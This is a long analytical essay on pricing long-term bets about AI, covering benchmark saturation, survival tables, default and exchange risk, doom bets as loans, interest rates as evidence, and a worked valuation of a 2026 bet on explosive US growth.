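A larger class of benchmarks helps with some of this. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and judged 29 of them saturated, meaning that the best models had become too hard to tell apart. They divide the gap between the first and fifth scores by its standard error, and count a benchmark as saturated if the result is below about 0.6. A benchmark can therefore saturate at a low score if the leading models are all stuck there, so 29 out of 60 is not the share that reached 90%.

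Age made less difference than a constant hazard would predict. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. If the younger group were a year old on average and all benchmarks shared a constant hazard, about 94% would be saturated after five years. One explanation is a mixture, as with the keen and reluctant versions of OpenAI, in which some benchmarks are saturated almost immediately and others last for years. Another is that Akhtar and colleagues mostly chose benchmarks that developers were still using, so their sample left out many old benchmarks that had already been solved. Under either explanation, a life table that treated all benchmarks alike would be misleading.

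The results also went out of date quickly. Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had resisted saturation, and by July Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original version. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) covers an even larger collection of 3,765 benchmarks, but only 51% of them had results from three or more dates. The rest had too few to show when they became saturated.

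### When to prefer the base rate to the price

A base rate beats a market price when there are plenty of similar cases and little or no trading. The bettors' own deaths are the clearest example. Another is the chance that a benchmark proves flawed, which no exchange quotes. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, and the faulty ones were 51.5 months old on average, against 31 months for the rest. The problems range from wrong answers to test questions that had leaked into training data, and not all of them would disrupt a bet. Still, two people planning a five-year bet on a benchmark should expect somebody to find fault with it, and should price the refund clause accordingly.

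For AGI itself, a market price is the better starting point for the years a ladder covers, even when trading is thin, because traders can consider what AI systems can already do. Extending the ladder past its last deadline requires guessing the hazard, so the result should come with a range, such as 59% to 74% for an OpenAI announcement by the end of 2033. Laplace's rule and Davidson's version are only a fairly loose check on that range, because they concern the capability rather than an announcement.

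They can still show how much evidence a confident bettor needs. Ann puts the chance that an AI system passes the test by the end of 2033 at 30%. If she starts from Laplace's 9%, the evidence she has seen must be about 4.3 times as likely if she wins as if she loses. If she starts from Davidson's 1/300, it must be about 23 times as likely. A few spectacular benchmark scores are probably not evidence that strong, because models have beaten dozens of benchmarks without becoming AGI. If those scores are all Ann has, she should either defend a higher starting point than 1/300 or ask for longer odds than 4 to 1.

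## Will the winner be alive, get paid and be able to use the money?

Ann could get the odds exactly right and still end up with nothing, because she or Ben may die before 2034, Ben may refuse to pay, or the money may be useless by then. Death is the easiest of these risks to price.

### Two lives over seven and twenty years

Suppose a 40-year-old man and a 60-year-old man make a bet. According to the Social Security Administration's life table, the older man has a 90.4% chance (76,416/84,544) of living another seven years, and the younger man has a 97.5% chance. If their deaths are independent, the chance that both live that long is the product, 88.1%.

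| | 40-year-old alive | 60-year-old alive | Both alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, after 7 years | 97.5% | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| Men, after 20 years | 89.3% | 60.1% | 53.6% |
| Women, after 7 years | 98.6% | 93.9% | 92.7% |
| Women, after 20 years | 93.6% | 70.9% | 66.4% |

In a twenty-year bet, about as long as the one between Barnett and Sanders, at least one of the two men would die before the end almost half the time. Actual survival rates are probably a little higher, since the table leaves out future medical progress and people with money to spare for long bets tend to be healthier than average. The Social Security Administration (2016) also has cohort life tables, which follow everyone born in a given year, and has built them into software that calculates joint survival for couples planning their retirement, which two bettors could also use.

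How much a death matters depends on what the bettors have agreed. Suppose the bet lapses when either man dies. If it can only settle on a fixed date, this cuts both men's chances of collecting in the same proportion, so at odds of 4 to 1 the believer still breaks even if the milestone has a 20% chance of happening. But if the bet settles as soon as the milestone arrives, the believer can win early. If the milestone would arrive after five years or not at all, there is a 92% chance that both men will be alive for the believer to collect. The sceptic can't collect until the full twenty years have passed, and there is only a 54% chance that both men will live that long. The believer then breaks even at about 13%, so the same odds are a much better deal for him.

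An estate clause removes this effect. If the loser dies, his estate pays, and if the winner dies, his heirs collect, so neither man's age matters. The clause assumes that the bettors care about their heirs. To a 60-year-old man who doesn't, $100 in twenty years is worth at most $60, even before discounting for interest. Naming a charity as the payee suits such a bettor better, since a charity can collect whichever bettor has died. The loser's estate still needs enough money to pay, unless he handed over the stake at the start.

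### When the loser doesn't pay

Ann has only Ben's promise of $400. If she is sure to pay her own $100 but thinks there is a 90% chance that Ben will pay, his promise is worth $360 to her, and her break-even chance of winning rises slightly, from 20% to 21.7%. The increase is larger if the milestone itself makes Ben less able to pay. If an AI that passes the test has probably also taken his job, leaving only a 60% chance that he pays, Ann needs a 29.4% chance of winning to break even.

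In the blog post *Long Term Bets*, Jeff Kaufman writes that when he bets with people he trusts, he confirms the bet by email. When the sum is larger or there is less trust, both sides can pay into an investment account that goes to the winner, though one of them might still cheat or disappear.

Both sides of a bet on an exchange pay in advance, which removes the risk that the loser defaults but leaves the risk that the exchange does. Intrade, whose prices were Page and Clemen's evidence on long horizons, stopped all trading on 10 March 2013. Its notice to members, reproduced in Sethi (2013), cited possible financial irregularities and said Intrade had closed every open contract at that day's fair market value. Members would receive no payments until an investigation ended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Irish online betting site Intrade shuts down over 'irregularities'*. An audit found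 $2.6 million of suspicious payments to the company's founder, who had died nearly two years before the closure. In April a director said Intrade needed $700,000 immediately to avoid liquidation. More than a year later, Intrade was still promising refunds on its website.

Closing contracts at market value especially hurts people with long bets. Someone who had bought a contract at 20¢, and would have been proved right in five years, got only the market price that Sunday, perhaps 25¢, and then had to wait for the money. That roughly repays the stake but leaves out most of the profit from being right. If a trader sees a 1% chance each year that the exchange will fail and return nothing, the chance of losing everything over seven years is about 7%. The trader should want about one extra percentage point of return a year, on top of interest, to cover that risk.

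### What Long Bets charges for safety

Long Bets, the site that runs Kurzweil and Kapor's bet on the Turing test, collects both stakes at the start so that the loser can't default, and pays the winnings to a charity so that the payout doesn't depend on the winner being alive. The stakes must be equal and at least $200 each. Publishing a prediction costs another $50, and a bet must run for at least two years. The stakes go into the Farsight Fund, a cautious investment fund. The Long Now Foundation keeps half of the fund's growth to pay for the service, and the winner's charity gets the other half along with both stakes.

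Gwern worked out in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* how expensive this is. He assumed that the stock market returns 7% a year and guessed that a stake on Long Bets earns 3% at best. A bettor who could otherwise invest the stake and donate it later comes out ahead only if

2p × 1.03^t > 1.07^t,

where p is the chance of winning and t is the number of years. The 2 is there because the winner's charity receives both stakes.

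| Length of bet | Chance of winning needed if the fund earns 3% | If it earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% | 57% |
| 5 years | 60% | 70% |
| 10 years | 73% | 98% |
| 15 years | 89% | impossible |
| 20 years | impossible | impossible |

If a bet lasts more than about 18 years, even someone certain of winning would do better in an index fund. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet lasts 27 years. Under Gwern's assumptions, their $20,000 grows to about $44,000 for the winner's charity, but the winner's own $10,000 would have grown to $62,000 in the stock market.

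The comparison is slightly unfair because the stock market's higher return is partly a reward for more risk. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019), another of Kaufman's posts, compares Long Bets with a donor-advised fund, an account that invests money already promised to charity. If both earned 7% a year and the foundation took half of the growth at the end, a ten-year bettor would need a 66% chance of winning to match the fund. The foundation's share would therefore be a serious cost even if it invested less cautiously.

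Warren Buffett's bet that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds was by far the largest on the site, but it didn't use the Farsight Fund. Its $640,000 went into a US Treasury bond and later into shares of Buffett's own company. When Gwern counted in February 2017, the other 19 open bets totaled less than $42,000. He recommended closing the site, although he had found no complaints about how its bets were judged.

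### A bet on when money becomes worthless

Keeping the stakes safe does not help if the bet is on the end of the world. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2007. Plagues, wars and superhuman AI would all disrupt the settlement of trades, so an ordinary contract on them would pay out only when nobody could collect. He also included good outcomes, in which AI makes people so rich that they no longer need money.

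Yudkowsky's solution was to reverse the order of payment. Suppose Ann thinks gold will be worthless from 2020, and Ben thinks it will last until 2030. Ben pays Ann an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020, and Ann then pays Ben two ounces a year from 2020 to 2030. If Ann is right, she gets ten ounces and never has to pay them back. If Ben is right, he pays ten ounces and receives twenty. Yudkowsky hoped that if enough people traded such contracts, the market would settle on a date.

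Hanson replied that it would only settle on an interest rate. Each ounce Ben pays comes back as two ounces ten years later, so he is lending gold at 7.2% a year. The agreed rate depends on whether lenders and borrowers expect anyone to be around to repay, but also on how much they prefer having things sooner, and Hanson saw no easy way to separate the two. He would have liked markets for very long loans, but traders in them would think about whatever affected the price most, which might have nothing to do with AI. Yudkowsky later added a note to his proposal accepting that Hanson was right.

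Another commenter thought the market would mostly measure the traders' own life expectancy. Someone who expects to be dead by 2030 is happy to borrow until then, whatever happens to the world. The life table supports this objection, since it gives a 60-year-old man a 40% chance of dying within twenty years, an average of 2.5% a year. If he also thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will end the world in that time, that adds only about 0.5% a year, so his own risk of death should affect the interest rate he accepts almost five times as much as the AI risk does.

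Yudkowsky's answer to this was to make the bettor's estate liable. He suggested that Kurzweil's estate could pay the estate of the AI sceptic Douglas Hofstadter, and a reader checked that both men had children. But an old man who doesn't care what his heirs owe can still borrow money and spend it before he dies, leaving nothing in his estate to pay the debt.

### Two bets paid in advance

Two pairs of people have since made simpler versions of Yudkowsky's bet, with one payment in each direction. In one, Yudkowsky himself took the believer's side against Caplan. In the other, Vasco Grilo, a donor to animal charities, paid Greg Colbourn, who thought AI would probably kill everyone within a few years.

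| | Caplan and Yudkowsky | Grilo and Colbourn |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic pays at the start | $100, due before 1 February 2017 | €10,000, in 2024 |
| Believer repays | $200, adjusted for US inflation | €20,000, adjusted for US inflation from April 2024 to December 2027 |
| Date of the test | start of 1 January 2030 | end of 2027 |
| Repayment is due unless | AI outside human control has ended the world | Colbourn and all his heirs are dead |
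| Interest above inflation | 5.5% a year | 20.8% a year |

The money doubles over 13 years in the first bet, a yearly rate of 5.5% (2^(1/13) = 1.055), and over 3.67 years in the second, or 20.8% a year (2^(1/3.67) = 1.208).

*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a post by Caplan, gives the full terms, which are unusually thorough for a $100 bet. The world has not ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". If someone uses an AI under their control to end the world on purpose, Caplan wins but would have trouble collecting. If Caplan dies, his heirs can claim the $200, and Yudkowsky's main heir has to pay it if they inherited more than $200 from him. If the government stops publishing the consumer price index, the two men will agree on another measure.

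Colbourn's €10,000 went straight to PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. Grilo plans to give his winnings to an animal charity.

### Why the believer's probability cancels out

Accepting either bet doesn't necessarily mean putting the chance of catastrophe at 50% or more, even though both bets double the sceptic's money and so look like bets at even odds. Suppose Ann receives $100 and owes $200 unless a catastrophe happens. If she gives the catastrophe a probability of d, she expects to repay $200(1 − d), which equals $100 when d is 50%.

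But Ann could also borrow $100 from a bank. At 3% a year above inflation, she would owe $147 after 13 years, and a catastrophe would cancel that debt too.

| Ann's chance of catastrophe | Expected repayment to Ben | Expected repayment to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $198 | $145 |
| 50% | $100 | $73 |
| 90% | $20 | $15 |

The bank is about 27% cheaper in every row. In general, if Ben charges b a year and the bank charges l, Ann should prefer Ben's money only when

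(1 − d)(1 + b)^T < (1 − d)(1 + l)^T,

where T is the length of the loan in years. The 1 − d appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves b < l. A believer with a bank account should compare the two interest rates and ignore her views on AI.

Those views do affect whether she should borrow at all. If she plans to spend the money on a holiday, a higher d makes every loan cheaper. If she invests it, d cancels again, because a catastrophe would destroy the investment along with the debt.

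If Ben, the sceptic, invested his $100 instead of betting it, the end of the world would wipe that out too. Caplan saw this, and described his bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He also offered to extend the same terms to the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect in that case anyway.

The sceptic's decision shows how far he trusts the believer. Grilo's savings were in a global stock fund, which he expected to return 5% a year above inflation, or 20% over the term. To match that, a doubled payment needed at least a 60% chance of arriving (1.20/2), and he expected 90% of it to arrive. He put the chance of human extinction at one in ten million a year, but someone who put it at one in ten could have done the same calculation and accepted the bet.

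We can infer a little more from a sceptic's acceptance if he would otherwise have spent the money at once. If he values a dollar in 2027 as much as a dollar today and expects to receive 90% of what the believer owes him, he needs 2 × 0.9 × (1 − d) to exceed 1. His d must therefore be below 44%, which is a very loose limit for someone who argues that the risk is negligible.

### Colbourn's reasons

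Readers of the announcement made the bank-loan argument within days, and several concluded that Colbourn had made a bad bet. He had three replies.

He couldn't get a bank loan. He had assets but only a small, irregular income, and a lender had already refused him a mortgage. Without a cheaper loan, comparing interest rates wouldn't settle whether he should take the bet, but he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year. Even at 15%, the highest rate he seemed to fear, a €10,000 loan would have grown to a debt of about €16,700 by the end of the term, compared with €20,000 plus inflation under the bet. The crypto loan carried another risk, since he could have been forced to sell the collateral if it lost half its value.

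His main motive was publicity. A loan from a crypto platform would not have shown anyone what he believed, while a public bet for €10,000 showed that he was serious and started a long argument about AI risk. Publicity explains the high rate better than credit does. As one critic complained, it also makes it harder to infer his beliefs from the bet, because someone who values the attention at several thousand euros might accept these terms while believing that doom is quite unlikely.

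Colbourn also thought the money would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than almost twice as much would at the end of 2027. He would gladly repay it if it helped prevent the catastrophe. However, this is a reason to borrow, and money from a loan would have reached PauseAI just as quickly.

The naive reading is roughly right for Yudkowsky, who described his chances of having to repay as about 50% and said he expected to break even. But nobody could have inferred this from the terms alone, because 5.5% is an ordinary rate for a small personal loan, and a person with no fear of AI might have borrowed at that rate.

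Security is harder to arrange for these bets than for ordinary ones. If Colbourn had locked up €20,000 to guarantee the repayment, he would have received only €10,000 in return, leaving him with less to spend than before the bet. He looked into pledging his house but had heard that a court wouldn't enforce the contract. Without security, the sceptic depends on the believer's honour, and a believer who really expects the end has little reason to keep money in reserve. Grilo was somewhat reassured that Colbourn wanted the money for a cause and not for himself.

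### What bond markets should show

If a bet on catastrophe is a loan, interest rates should reflect how likely investors think catastrophe is. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument about AI in January 2023. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer or dead in twenty years. If enough investors held either belief, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. Rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors had failed to anticipate it.

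Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), starts from a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future out of impatience. σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years when interest rates change. A yearly chance of extinction has the same effect as extra impatience, so each percentage point of that chance adds about one percentage point to ρ.

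With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, close to what rich countries have had. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. With growth still at 1%, a 50% chance of extinction spread evenly over the 13 years of Yudkowsky's bet would add about 5.3 points, raising the real rate to 7.3%.

The rule also shows how much less winnings are worth if they arrive when everyone is rich. When σ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If Ann can win her $400 only in a world where she consumes twice as much, the $400 is worth as much to her as $200 today, and her break-even chance at 4 to 1 rises from 20% to 33%.

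*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used interest rates as evidence for the claim in its title. In May 2023, the real rate was 1.2% for one year and 1.6% for 30 years, and the paper called the one-year figure "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. That overstates the case, because a one-year rate depends on growth over the next year and is almost no evidence about 2043. Even the 30-year rate is weaker evidence than it seems.

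To see why, suppose investors are unsure whether growth will jump from 1% to 30% in 20 years and stay there. If it doesn't, a dollar paid in 30 years is worth 55¢ today at a rate of 2%. If it does, the dollar is worth only 3¢, because people will be so rich by then. The price of a 30-year bond is the average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, and the last column shows this price as a yearly rate.

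| Chance of explosive growth after 20 years | Price today of $1 in 30 years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.9¢ | 2.0% |
| 10% | 49.7¢ | 2.3% |
| 20% | 44.5¢ | 2.7% |
| 50% | 28.9¢ | 4.1% |
| 100% | 3.0¢ | 11.7% |

If the formula is right, low rates are good evidence that investors are not certain of explosive growth, but they do little to rule out a 10% or 20% chance of it, the range that matters for most bets on growth. A change of 0.3 or 0.7 points could have many other causes. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), for example, report that a Federal Reserve governor blamed tariffs and other fiscal policy for strong downward pressure on the underlying real rate, while his colleagues debated AI's effect on it.

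### Does faster growth really raise rates?

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, which pay a real rate directly, and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher real rates, and high rates tended to come before high growth. But applying this relationship to 30% growth is a guess, because these countries' growth forecasts differ by a few percentage points at most, and the main tests left out any survey in which the forecast had moved by more than half a point since the last one.

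The paper lists ways its argument might fail. If AI creates new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich they become, and they would keep saving. The same is true if people care only about how much they have compared with their neighbours. Uncertainty also lowers rates, because cautious people save more when they don't know what is coming. The formula then subtracts half the variance of growth divided by σ². With σ at 1, expected growth of 3% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points give 1% + 3% − 2%, or 2%, the same rate as in a world without AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected more generally that "economic growth" is not one thing, so the effect on saving depends on what is growing.

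Critics have also questioned the extinction half of the argument. One reader doubted that people who fear doom really spend their savings, comparing them to losing card players who plan for the few cards that could still rescue them. Someone who likewise plans only for the futures in which she survives will save as much as before.

Maresca, who ran the simulated markets, has argued both sides of whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) predicted that rates would rise as people raced to build up wealth before AI arrives. His newer paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), finds that the safe interest rate could fall to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. In this model AI takes over most human work, so the gains go to people who own shares. Everyone else expects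 to be poorer and wants safe savings, and their demand sets the price of bonds. Very low rates, which usually suggest that investors expect a slump, can therefore occur during a boom.

The best evidence on what investors do is *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026), an event study of US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simplest version of the theory implies that they should have risen.

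Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether Metaculus' median date for AGI had moved earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the releases where the date had moved earlier. Around the others, yields changed less, and those changes could have been due to chance.

By the Ramsey rule, the average fall means that investors cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty, by 0.098 points. Neither seems a natural response to faster progress in AI. Maresca's model offers another explanation, and the economist Ricardo Caballero has suggested that the gains go to rich people who save most of what they get. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* presents a third, in which AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. None explains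 why yields didn't rise after releases that were bad news, though Andrews and Farboodi suspect that even those were mildly good news about AI in the longer run.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Thirty releases in three busy years is also a small sample, although the result held when any three were dropped. Still, it is enough to undermine the original inference. If news that AGI is closer lowers long-term rates, low rates can't show that investors think it is far away.

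By contrast, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate from technology companies' enormous spending on AI that the people in charge of it expect high economic growth, with a lot of uncertainty. In a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations had not yet appeared in interest rates.

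Anyone who thinks the bond market is wrong can bet against it, and might not have to wait for AGI to get paid. If other investors come to agree in 2028, interest rates rise and the bet pays then, while money is still useful. Strange Loop Canon, a blog on technology and economics, considered trades for people who expect AI to end in disaster, including betting on higher interest rates and buying options that pay if shares crash. But these people might run out of money before anyone agrees with them, and the trades only work if there is some warning. The blogger initially thought that believers in sudden doom had no excuse for not betting on the markets, but later conceded that nothing on offer would pay them in time.

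## What odds result when every correction is applied to one real bet?

In August 2026, five people staked a total of $300,000 on whether the US economy will grow explosively before 2034. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie, and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that it will. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. Those odds of 4 to 1 against imply a 20% probability of explosive growth. The methods described so far suggest odds nearer 12 to 1, though the plausible range is very wide.

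### The terms

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* records the terms of the bet, which is split into three pairs. MacAskill stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Albanie and Cohen each stake $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. The fast side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier.

Moll posted the peak clause during the two days of negotiations on X. Under the clause, a recovery from a slump doesn't count as a boom. In the second quarter of 2021, US output was 12.4% higher than a year before, but only because the pandemic had closed much of the economy in 2020. Output was 2.2% above its peak at the end of 2019.

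MacAskill posted another clause, under which only humans count as population. Without it, if official statistics ever counted AI systems as people, 350 million of them would roughly halve GDP per person, and the fast side could lose during a boom.

The stakes rise with US consumer prices. At 3% inflation, Moll's $40,000 would become about $50,000 by early 2034. The stakes earn no return above inflation, unlike those in Barnett and Sanders's bet, which follow an index fund.

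The fast side wins as soon as an official release shows a qualifying quarter, so it could collect in 2030. The slow side has to wait for the first estimate of the last quarter of 2033, due in early 2034. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the third official estimate of that quarter, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. A neutral arbiter would settle any dispute, but the bettors haven't chosen one. Nobody has handed over any money, so the winner will have to trust the loser to pay.

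The winning condition doesn't require AI to cause the growth, so a war boom would also count. But the threshold is harder to reach than it may sound, because the growth has to come within one year. If GDP per person grew by 14% every year from 2027 to 2033, Americans would be two and a half times as rich, and the slow side would still win.

The 4 to 1 odds also imply a much higher yearly chance here than in Barnett and Sanders's bet. A 20% chance spread evenly over their bet's 20 years is 1.1% a year, while the same chance over the new bet's term of less than seven and a half years is 3% a year. The new bet needs only half as much growth, and only in one country, which may justify some of the difference.

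### A base rate from the official data

The quarterly figures in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026) begin in 1947, so a quarter could first have qualified in 1948, and none has. The largest rise in total output over an earlier peak was 11.6%, in the last quarter of 1950. The rise per person was smaller because the population was growing.

The bet uses a different series, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026). Year-over-year growth in that series was 2.3%, 1.9% and 1.8% in the first three quarters of 2026, so the AI boom had not yet brought growth near 15%.

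If the last quarter of 2026 also passes without a success, there will have been 79 years without one. Laplace's rule would then give a 7/(79 + 7 + 1), or 8%, chance of at least one success in the seven years from 2027 to 2033. The fair odds would be about 11 to 1 against. Counting in quarters instead of years makes almost no difference.

The starting date makes a large difference. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025) has annual figures back to 1929 and shows growth of 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943. The population was growing by a little over 1% a year, so growth per person would probably have passed the 15% test in all three years.

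| Record used | Successes | Chance in 2027–33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–2026 | 0 | 8% |
| 1930–2026, counting the war as one success | 1 | 13% |
| 1930–2026, counting each war year | 3 | 24% |

The 8% is a better starting point than the last row, which would make 4 to 1 a good deal for the fast side. The three war years weren't independent, since one mobilisation produced all of them, and it began with millions of people out of work after the Depression. An economy with few idle workers can't repeat that just by hiring. The 8% still isn't cautious, since Davidson's starting chance of 1/300 a year, which he chose for AGI, would give less than 2% with the same 79 years of failure.

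### Prices and panels

No market price matches this bet exactly. The Manifold question *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* stood at 26% in August 2025. If the yearly chance stayed constant, that would be 32% over seven years. The question covers every developed country with more than two million people, so the chance for the United States alone must be lower, perhaps half, or 16%. The bet's lower threshold of 15% raises the chance.

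The question's wording is also a little too easy to satisfy. Its premise is that no developed nation has ever grown that fast, but Ireland's GDP rose by about 25% in 2015, when multinational companies moved assets there on paper. Only seven people had traded, with Ṁ222 of play money between them, so the 26% needs a wide margin of error. It doesn't need to be corrected up or down for thin trading, because Page and Clemen found no systematic bias from thin trading on Intrade.

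Crowd forecasts similar to Barnett's growth bets have a later deadline and a higher threshold. In 2025, Metaculus implied a 15% chance of world growth above 30% in some year before 2043, and Manifold gave 45%. If the chance is the same every year, these become 6% and 21% over seven years. The probabilities for the bets should be lower if explosive growth is more likely in the 2040s than in the 2020s, but higher because 15% growth in one rich country is easier to reach than 30% worldwide. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

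Specialists sound much more sceptical. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. Klement reports that nobody except the AI industry insiders expects growth above 4% a year, even if AI progresses rapidly. The chart he describes shows the median of each group's central forecasts, so "nobody" is too strong. A forecaster whose central figure is 4% may also still see some chance of 15%.

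The bet depends entirely on that small chance. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 30% chance and thinks that, if it happens, there is a 10% chance it would bring a qualifying quarter by 2033. Multiplying the two gives 3%. Both inputs are guesses, since they can't be derived from a median.

Chivers (2026) writes in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that growth in the fastest scenarios could reach levels "not seen since World War II". Taken literally, that would include the 17–19% growth of the war years, which would win the bet. Klement's 4% suggests that most of the panel meant much lower growth.

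Official projections are even less useful for estimating the small chance of a boom. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*, the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project growth below 2% a year for the next decade, while Goldman Sachs expects slightly more than 2%. A 20% chance of one year at 15% instead of 2% adds only 0.26 points to average yearly growth over ten years (0.2 × 13/10). A forecaster who believed in that chance could still publish a figure close to 2%, especially if the figure described the most likely path rather than an average of all possible paths.

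| Evidence | Converted chance for this bet |
|---|---|
| Official data since 1948 | 8% |
| Metaculus, world growth above 30% | 6% |
| Manifold, world growth above 30% | 21% |
| Manifold, developed country above 20% | 16% |
| Expert panel, with the guesses above | 3% |

The average of the five rows, weighted equally, is 11%. Correcting Manifold's original quotes for the favourite-longshot bias, with Le's average power of 1.32, lowers it to 10%. That correction comes from real-money exchanges and may not suit play money, but applying it makes little difference here. Equal weighting is a judgement too, and someone who trusts only the panel or only Manifold will get a very different answer.

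Forecasts that Erdil and Barnett, who have studied the question for years, compared in a 2025 Epoch AI podcast offer a rough check. Barnett's median for growth of 30% was about 20 years away, partly because he was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything would cause it. If the yearly chance is constant, that median implies a 22% chance within seven years. Erdil expected it to take around 35 years for growth above 5% to last a couple of years. On the same assumption, that implies a 13% chance within seven years, and his chance of 15% growth must be lower. So 10% is lower than Barnett's forecast implies but may be higher than Erdil's does.

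### From a chance to fair odds

With a 10% chance and no corrections, the fair odds are 9 to 1. The adjustment for locked-up money, which can be large on an exchange, doesn't apply because everyone keeps their stake until the bet ends. The 10% also doesn't need correcting for an exchange discount, since none of the forecasts behind it came from a real-money market.

The payment dates do affect the fair odds. If fast growth comes, it will probably come late in the period, so suppose the fast side would collect in early 2032 on average, two years before the slow side could. If a bettor values money 2% less for each year of delay, a dollar won in 2032 is worth about 4% more than a dollar lost in 2034. This lowers the fair odds from 9-to-1 to 8.7-to-1.

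The state of the economy requires a larger adjustment, because the fast side collects only in a boom, when a dollar probably matters less. If the bettors would then consume 25% more than they would in 2034 without a boom, each dollar of winnings is worth 80¢, by the rule that a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The slow side can discount the dollars it would pay in a boom by the same amount, so both sides should accept odds of about 10.8 to 1.

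The adjustment would reverse if Albanie or Cohen lost his income because of the boom, since the bet would then work as insurance for him. MacAskill's case is different because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. The charity might have much more to do by then, or the important decisions might already have been made.

The last correction is for default. As in Ann and Ben's bet, a 10% chance that the other side doesn't pay would alone raise the fast side's break-even chance from 20% to 21.7%. Ho accounts for five-sixths of the slow side's money. If he failed to pay, Albanie and Cohen would both get nothing, because each pair has its own bet and Moll would owe them nothing. But Ho could make payment easier by owning shares that would rise sharply in an AI boom. The terms also don't cover a bettor's death, though for men of about 40 this is a smaller risk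 over seven years than a 10% chance of default.

The slow side faces the same problem in reverse. If Moll and Ho are sure to pay if they lose but have only a 90% chance of collecting if they win, they break even when the chance of fast growth is 18.4%. Two honest groups who distrust each other equally would therefore both find the bet less attractive. An escrow account could fix that, which no change in the odds could do, but it would lock up $300,000.

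All the corrections fit into one formula:

fair odds = (1 − p)/(p × v × d).

Here p is the chance of fast growth, v is the value of a dollar won relative to a dollar lost, and d is the chance that the slow side pays. With p at 10%, v at 0.83 (1.04 × 0.8) and d at 90%, the odds are 12 to 1.

| Step | Input | Source | Fair odds after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 79 years, no success | official GDP data, Laplace's rule | 11.4 to 1 |
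| Add forecasts | converted chances from 3% to 21%, average 11% | Metaculus, Manifold, expert panel | 8.1 to 1 |
| Correct Manifold's prices | power of 1.32 | Le's calibration results | 9 to 1 |
| Locked-up money | none | terms of the bet | 9 to 1 |
| Earlier payment | two years at 2% | terms, assumed date and rate | 8.7 to 1 |
| Richer economy | a dollar won is worth 80¢ | assumption | 10.8 to 1 |
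| Default by the slow side | 10% | assumption | 12 to 1 |

At the actual odds of 4 to 1, the last three corrections together raise the fast side's break-even chance from 20% to 25%. Only the fast side would ask for the default correction, because Moll and Ho have no reason to offer better odds if they know they will pay. For them, a 10% chance of fast growth justifies 10.8 to 1.

### Which inputs matter

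The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Changed from | Changed to | Fair odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of fast growth | 10% | 3% | 43 to 1 |
| | | 21% | 5 to 1 |
| Value of a dollar won in a boom | 80¢ | 50¢ | 19 to 1 |
| | | $1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| | | $1.25 | 7.7 to 1 |
| Chance that the slow side pays | 90% | 70% | 15.4 to 1 |
| | | 100% | 10.8 to 1 |
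| Gap between payment dates | 2 years | none | 12.5 to 1 |
| | | 4 years | 11.5 to 1 |

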